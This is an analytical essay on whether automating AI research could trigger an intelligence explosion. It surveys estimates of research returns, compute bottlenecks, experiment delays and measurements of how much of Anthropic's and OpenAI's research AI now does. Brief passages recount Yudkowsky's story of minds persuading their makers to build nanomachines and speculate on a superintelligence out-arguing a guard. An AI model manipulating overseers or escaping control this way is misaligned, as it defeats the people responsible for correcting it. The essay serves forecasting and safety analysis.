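| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

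Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The six studies are also not independent, since several share authors, methods or data. Averaging their estimates therefore wouldn't justify concluding that *r* is safely above 1.

Tadepalli's own estimate of *r* depends heavily on how one measures efficiency. He combines four measurements. One is the computing power that models with published weights need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, which on its own would make *r* about 1.36. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which would give 1.15. In computer vision it halved every nine months, which would give 1.07.

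The fourth measurement is very different. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If we counted only that gain, *r* would be about 0.1, and self-improvement on a fixed stock of processors would quickly run out.

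This matters because laboratories were rapidly increasing their computing power throughout the period these studies cover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that an estimate may credit software with gains that more computing power produced or made possible, which would bias *r* upward. It also notes that earlier estimates measure only training efficiency. Improvements in the efficiency of running a trained model should count too, because that efficiency determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Including them could raise *r*.

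The measure of research effort is just as debatable. Tadepalli counts staff, but researchers also use processors to run experiments and, increasingly, AI assistants. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grew at that rate instead of at the rate of staff, Tadepalli's *r* would fall from 1.07 to 0.77. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so their *r* is 1. They also mention an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of making a model grows tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, *r* would then be about 2.1.

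### Whether better software means more research

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate *q*. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Studies of how scores rise with computing power suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For research effort to double as well, each point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

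This makes *q* about 0.6, so *r* would have to exceed 1.7 for self-improvement to accelerate. Of the central estimates in the table, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is that high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but say it has been getting stronger. They call the calculation rough, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. The calculation also describes AI that assists people. An AI that could do all the research, as in the simple model, might have a much higher *q*.

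Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Making AI cheaper to run doesn't speed up the tasks that only people can do, so they eventually limit the pace of research. Giving AI more kinds of task also helps only up to a point, because the same processors then have to handle more tasks.

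Growth therefore accelerates in his model only if two ratios both exceed 1. One is the *r* for efficiency, which is 1.07. The other compares the growth of AI's range of tasks with the growth of research effort. To estimate it, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks on which METR timed people. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still had to do. The ratio is then 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

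He then drew 200,000 sets of values at random from the plausible range of each input. Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect what different studies have found. His more robust result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws where efficiency grew fastest, and in none of the fifth where it grew slowest. Measuring more accurately how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run would therefore do more to settle the dispute than improving the measurement of anything else in the model.

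The 3.45 figure is less reliable than its size suggests. It depends on the assumptions that real AI research contains short and long tasks in the same proportions as METR's collection, and that an AI able to do a four-hour programming task can do any four-hour research task. But choosing which experiment to run may take a good researcher only ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

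### Beyond the measured range

Someone who uses *r* to predict a thousandfold gain in efficiency assumes that *r* will stay above 1 while research effort doubles ten times. The figures for laboratory staff cover about three years, in which staff doubled fewer than four times and most of the researchers were human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that economists have tested growth models of this kind only on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

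There are specific reasons to expect *r* or *q* to change. Some kinds of software are close to a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient in this respect. AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose that two processes each account for half of the cost of making a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so the system becomes slightly less than twice as efficient, and further work on that process would save almost nothing. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If nine-tenths of a computation can become faster without limit and the rest can't become faster at all, the whole can become at most ten times faster.

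Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. Suppose *r* is 1.5 for the first five doublings and 0.7 after that. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fifth doubling takes less than five months. The sixth takes more than six months, and the ninth takes longer than the first. Someone who measured *r* correctly during the first three years would have wrongly predicted an explosion.

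A low *r* in the past also doesn't rule out a higher one later, because researchers might discover a new approach to AI with many easy improvements still to make. But an author who relies on this possibility needs evidence for it, just as Bostrom needs evidence for his single clever insight. The existing estimates are a reasonable guide to the next two or three doublings, but little better than a guess for ten. Even over the shorter range, they leave open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

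A thousandfold gain in efficiency wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence either. Whitfill and Wu point out that explosive growth in the quality of algorithms implies explosive growth in intelligence only if intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective compute rises. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. Because it is easy to check whether a new algorithm runs faster, AI might become extremely good at finding faster algorithms while improving slowly at negotiation, medicine or politics, where good data are scarce and results take longer to judge. Its software could then improve explosively without the AI becoming better than people at nearly all cognitive work.

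## Limits set by computing power, experiments and time

If a company replaces a thousand researchers with a million AI systems, its research may not become a thousand times faster, because the systems need processors to test their ideas and have to wait for the results. Tadepalli says his model covers only how far AI can take over people's thinking. It leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments and training, which could prevent an explosion even where both of his ratios are above 1.

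### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which the firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, and a laboratory responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The elasticity is low between drivers and cars, since a taxi company with ten cars gains little from hiring a hundredth driver. It is high between gas and oil for a bakery that can heat its ovens with either, since the bakery loses little if it runs out of oil.

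Let *L* be research labour and *K* computing power, both set to 1 at today's level. If they have equal weight, a common formula for the speed of research is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and *Y* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*). With *K* fixed at 1, ten times the labour makes research 1.82 times as fast, a hundred times the labour makes it 1.98 times as fast, and unlimited labour at most doubles it.

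| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but if σ is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters at first.

The result also depends on the weights given to computing power and labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that a leading laboratory spends about two-thirds of its research money on computing power. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour makes research only 1.5 times as fast. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but fixed computing power still cuts the returns to research to a third, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* below 1.

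Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an argument by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. It concluded that self-improvement on fixed processors would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

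### Two answers from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, of staff, pay, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then checked how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing power became cheaper relative to pay.

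In their first specification, the inputs to research are labour and computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. In the second, the inputs are labour and experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

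The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that over several years researchers' pay doubles, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, and the largest training run comes to need a thousand times as much computing power. A laboratory responds by giving each researcher a thousand times as much. Pay has risen 20-fold relative to the price of computing power, and computing power per researcher has risen a thousandfold, so σ is about 2.3. But an experiment as large as the biggest training run now costs a hundred times as much as before, or fifty times as much relative to pay. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the change in relative price, so σ is zero.

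Whitfill and Wu don't say which specification is right. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first specification were right. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of 1, and with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at around 300 times today's speed.

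The weakest part of the data is research computing power, which the companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio has changed, their second estimate could be badly wrong. Using a fixed ratio in effect assumes that each company could always run the same number of large experiments.

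If σ is above 1, self-improvement on fixed processors accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, it keeps accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, in which case even a human team of fixed size would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. Whether self-improvement can keep accelerating therefore depends heavily on σ, which they estimate at either 2.58 or roughly zero.

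### Cheaper experiments

The main reply to the sceptics is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same processors. Forethought argues that the sceptics were therefore wrong to treat experiments as a fixed input.

A sceptic can answer that better software doesn't increase the number of experiments that matter, which are those close in size to the largest training runs. Each experiment achieves more, but so does the final training run it is meant to inform. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to predict large results from small experiments. It adds that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If these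 experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it hasn't.

This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. But a few companies now own much of the computing power, so the number of experiments a leading laboratory can run may not have fallen as much as the number the world can run. If OpenAI really spent nine times as much on experiments as on final runs, it could have repeated its final runs nine times.

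Forethought also distrusts estimates of σ from other industries, because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter workers, and usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case computing power wouldn't hold progress back much until AI labour had grown at least a thousandfold. The table above suggests that the effect begins earlier. With a thousand times the labour, research would be only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, compared with 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

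The history of algorithms offers some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. Josephson concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. A critic replied that the three largest all began on tiny models. Both may be right, since researchers can invent a method on a small model and still need a large one to learn how much it helps. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that scale-dependent innovations, like those Gundlach and colleagues identified, make computing power a bottleneck.

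In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) catalogues 36 innovations that went into two large language models and estimates how much computing power researchers needed to develop each one. Among innovations that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Even so, he finds that a cap on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow progress in algorithms dramatically. That supports Forethought's position, but if the requirement kept doubling, it would be 32 times as high after five years, and the cap would matter more each year.

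### Testing researchers instead of algorithms

Ho and Whitfill think that existing data can't settle the dispute and that experiments could. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs perform in large ones. But testing an innovation at the largest scale takes as much computing power as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

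Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory should vary both labour and computing power at random. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would be cheap but not very informative. If labour and computing power have equal weights, doubling the researchers makes research 33% faster when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, 41% faster when it is 1 and 46% faster when it is 2. Few managers could tell these apart. Ten times the labour would make research 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as fast. A laboratory can easily multiply AI labour by ten, so an experiment with AI labour would give a much clearer result.

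*RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that gives an AI researcher a fixed budget and charges it for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Repeating a task with different budgets shows how much the results depend on resources. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs by AI coding agents. Among runs with the same agent and the same model, those that used more computing power tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. But an agent whose search is going well may carry on for longer, so the correlation doesn't show that computing power caused the higher scores. Assigning budgets at random would remove that doubt, though only for small tasks.

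### Waiting

Suppose researchers spend 80 days of a 100-day project thinking and writing code, and the other 20 waiting for experiments. If they thought a thousand times faster, they would finish their own work in about two hours but still wait 20 days, so the project would go about five times as fast. Making their thinking another thousand times faster would save almost no time, but halving the wait would make the project go about twice as fast again.

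More researchers can't always shorten the wait either. Suppose the 20 days consist of four five-day experiments, and the result of each determines the design of the next. If each experiment has three possible results, the laboratory could cover every possibility by running 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments at once. It would finish in five days, but it would need forty times as many processors. Its original processors, which can run only one experiment at a time, would take 200 days to run all 40.

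Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual growth model has no limit of this kind. With infinitely many researchers, the model would predict infinite progress almost immediately. They think this is implausible even if every researcher were as good as Alec Radford, because experiments take time and some discoveries can only be made after others.

Training a new model also takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses three months as the typical length of a training run. At that rate, a laboratory that trains each model from scratch and needs each one to design the next can produce only four generations a year. If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the tenth doubling takes six weeks, half the length of one training run.

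Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that the time needed to train new models is a real obstacle but argue that there may be ways around it. A laboratory could give an existing model further training or better tools instead of starting again. It could also use more efficient software to train an equally good model in less time. But an efficiency gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable.

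### Processors, factories and electricity

All of this assumes a fixed stock of processors, but the stock has been growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports, in a November 2026 summary, that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and how fast chips exchange data, grew 4.6-fold. If both rates continue for three years, the world will be able to run almost a hundred times as many AI agents but have only about 18 times as much computing power for experiments. So AI labour may outgrow the resources for testing its ideas even if software doesn't improve.

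The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put it at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Data centres can be built quickly. The makers of the first Colossus data centre, in Tennessee, said they had it running in 122 days in 2024, but they used an existing factory building and bought finished chips. Chip plants take much longer to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began large-scale production in late 2024. Construction times for power stations vary more. Gas turbines can be ready fairly soon if a manufacturer has them in stock, but each of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took more than ten years to build.

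AI could shorten these times by improving designs and schedules, but thinking faster doesn't make concrete harden sooner. If a chip plant takes 42 months and AI eliminates the 12 months that people spend on design and planning, the plant still takes 30 months. Robots might build it faster, but they would have to be built first.

Money is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of such growth would raise its annual spending from $40 billion to about $2.6 trillion, roughly the yearly output of Italy. The growth will therefore slow unless AI produces enormous revenue, or investors expect it to.

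### Learning physics from a falling apple

An AI that needed fewer experiments would avoid much of the waiting. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a superintelligence would need very few. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140 by our standards, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of information a second. After a month and a half, astronomers have received about four million bits, which form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and then a third. By then, physicists have worked out that the pictures show moving objects in a world with five spatial dimensions, along with much of that world's physics.

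It turns out that people are living in a simulation made by aliens who think far more slowly than they do. Over half a billion years of their own time, which is three days for the aliens, the people learn the aliens' psychology, get access to the aliens' internet, and persuade someone to mix chemicals that produce tiny machines.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very inefficient use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis". He accepts that one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a message that repeats itself contains no more information than a compressed version of it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people have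 achieved.

One objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, is that many theories fit the evidence equally well. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. The first explanation is correct, but to believe it the AI would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture is out of view. More frames of the same apple don't help much, because the two-thousandth frame shows almost nothing that the first twenty didn't.

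The physicist also argues that some facts can't be observed without special equipment. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but in ten seconds this would move each of them by only about a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind. The evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and photographs of stars near the sun during an eclipse. The physicist's own pictures of an apple and some grass also illustrate the point, because they were computer graphics drawn by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

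One reader answered that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind that is better at mathematics, even though calculating with it takes much more work. If so, a superintelligence might consider both theories from the start. This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity. The physicist was attacking the stronger claim that the AI would have good reason to believe it.

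Intelligence can help engineers prepare for more than one possible result, but they sometimes still need an experiment to find out which theory is true. According to general relativity, a clock in orbit runs at a different rate from one on the ground, and a satellite navigation system that ignored this would soon be useless. When American engineers launched a test satellite in 1977, some people still doubted the effect, so the engineers included a correction that they could switch on later. They measured the clock in orbit for about 20 days, found that the prediction was right, and turned the correction on.

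Yudkowsky's story also includes experiments. The people in it read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the aliens did, and later use the aliens' laboratories. A real AI would likewise start with centuries of recorded observations. Forethought adds that AI researchers could invent algorithms that learn more from each example, and that these would very probably work on real-world tasks too. Such algorithms would reduce the number of observations an AI needs, but they wouldn't help when the available observations fit two theories equally well.

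### What nobody can predict

Chaos also limits what a superintelligence could predict, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts. Forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses from past records for the same place and season. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. Quantum physics also rules out perfect measurements, so beyond some point no amount of intelligence would help.

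Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of the human brain are chaotic. If they are, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how a guard would respond to an argument, and copying a brain in software would be much harder than many people expect. But they admit that nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects a person's behavior.

An agent can often succeed without predicting a chaotic system. A farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain in three weeks can still dig a reservoir. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* said that a well-designed AI asked for a plan would choose one that didn't depend on unpredictable things. Similarly, *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that players often do better by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

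Shortages of computing power, waiting times and missing instruments limit how fast an AI can learn. Underdetermination also slows it when the existing evidence fits several theories and a new experiment could decide between them. An AI could overcome all of these limits with enough time and resources, but chaos would still limit what it could know. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore has to deal mainly with the limits on how fast an AI can learn, while chaos matters more for claims about what a superintelligence could do once it existed.

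### Software-only and industrial takeoff

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software from loops in which it also improves chips or builds more of them. A software-only takeoff happens on existing processors, while an industrial takeoff also needs new chips, factories and power stations.

A software-only takeoff could start quickly because it needs no new hardware. But Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from more computing power. If so, and if computing power stopped growing, AI systems would have to double the pace of software improvement just to keep overall progress at its present speed. That pace would be limited by the computing power available for experiments and by how long experiments and training runs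 take.

Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could make AI training 100,000 times as efficient in less than a year. That would take almost 17 doublings, one every 22 days on average. If each generation of AI needed a three-month training run, most of the doublings would have to happen while the next model was still in training. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether laboratories can avoid long training runs.

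In an industrial takeoff, the supply of processors grows, which raises the maximum speed of research. Construction times, electricity and money become the main limits. An industrial takeoff also requires AI that is useful outside software, because someone has to build plants, run mines and get planning permission. As with the resource circle, an argument for an industrial takeoff has to explain how each stage provides the resources for the next.

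Cunningham and colleagues expect the industrial loops to be slower than the software loop, but show that the loops can reinforce each other. In their model, progress accelerates when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. Their rough figures of *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.6 give the software loop a strength of 0.6, so the loops through revenue, computing power and data would have to add more than 0.4 for progress to accelerate. They don't estimate that contribution, which is currently hard to measure because AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than AI revenue.

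## What is measured of AI's share in AI research

Some measurements cover how well AI systems do on test tasks, some how much of a company's research they do, and a few how much faster the company progresses because of them. A system can pass the tests without doing much of the research, and it can do much of the research without speeding up progress much if people then have to wait for something else. A takeoff depends on this speedup, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

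### Time horizons

The best-known test measure is METR's time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the average time of their successful attempts. METR then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success.

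The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task. AI systems usually finish the same task several times faster, so the horizon isn't how long they can work alone. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

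Kwa and colleagues thought that the horizon, which had been doubling about every seven months, might have grown faster from 2024. It reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives as "at least" 16 hours. That is at least three doublings in about a year, or one every four months. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because METR enlarged its collection of tasks in between. But when METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on the larger collection, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

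METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Suppose a system's odds of success halve whenever tasks get twice as long. A system with a horizon of 32 hours would then complete 80% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 64 hours would complete 89%. If METR had ten eight-hour tasks and nothing much longer, the first system would complete about eight and the second about nine, so one faulty task could double the estimate. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay people to spend a week or more on each.

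An accelerating takeoff would eventually bend the trend upwards. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. These models appeared before coding agents did much of the laboratories' work, so the result is weak evidence about the present. Faster doubling since then wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because companies were also adding chips and staff. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, and a program can score the results. The systems do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole.

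### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale that Epoch AI devised, which runs from AL0 (AI isn't involved) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

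Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, which would require AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy a solution. Anthropic derived these figures from internal work records, including Slack messages.

Given these shares, research could speed up by very different amounts. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If, in addition, another 64% of the work took half as long, research would go 2.4 times as fast. But if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would have done without it, such as extra checks of minor results, research might hardly speed up.

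The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months partly reflects where the levels begin. If Claude was already doing most of a task under close direction in February, a modest improvement could move the task from AL3 to AL4. Many tasks may have moved up at the same time.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up. Someone had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits the definition, since interns are expected to need supervision, but it means the agents also take up researchers' time.

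By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would make the workforce 4.1 times as large. Research would go about twice as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.5, using the last section's formula for combining labour and computing power with equal weights. However, running time is a poor measure of labour, because agents work faster than people but may spend hours on something that fails.

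OpenAI gives similar warnings about its own figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

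### From activity to results

Measured effects of AI tend to be smaller the closer the measure is to finished research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures about Anthropic. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

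One reason is that people have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code took half of a project's time and review the other half, writing it eight times as fast would make the project only 1.8 times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because there would be more code to review.

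The same pattern appears outside AI laboratories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some of the additional work may improve software in ways that a count of releases misses, but a forecaster who used the 180% figure to predict the speed of progress would be far too optimistic.

Surveys can also be unreliable. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR had seen that difficulty in its own 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked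 the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. They then asked each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects.

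The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and processors for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

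The agents' judgement was much worse. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and ended up with their least ambitious ideas. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

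An agent's own AI reviewer also rejected every draft. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that these biases probably didn't change the verdict. A more serious limitation is that Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from improving something that a program can score, a kind of work AI does better.

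Anthropic has also compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did better half the time. This is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. But a project needs a long series of decisions, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed largely because they didn't reverse their early decisions.

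AI agents may soon stop finding improvements even when a program can score the result. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. METR based this finding on a single run, and Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline on the same kind of task.

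### Level and rate

The technology writer Ramez Naam distinguishes between a level and a rate. In AI research, the level is how much AI contributes at a given time. Whether progress accelerates depends on the rate, which is how that contribution changes as the models improve.

Suppose a company's models would gain 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, and AI doubles the speed of research. The models then gain 20 points in the first year. If AI continues to double the speed, they gain 20 points in each of the next two years, so progress is faster than it was without AI but no longer accelerating. If better models make research faster still, the gains over the three years might instead be 20, 30 and 45 points. Someone who measures AI's contribution only in the first year can't tell which of these will happen.

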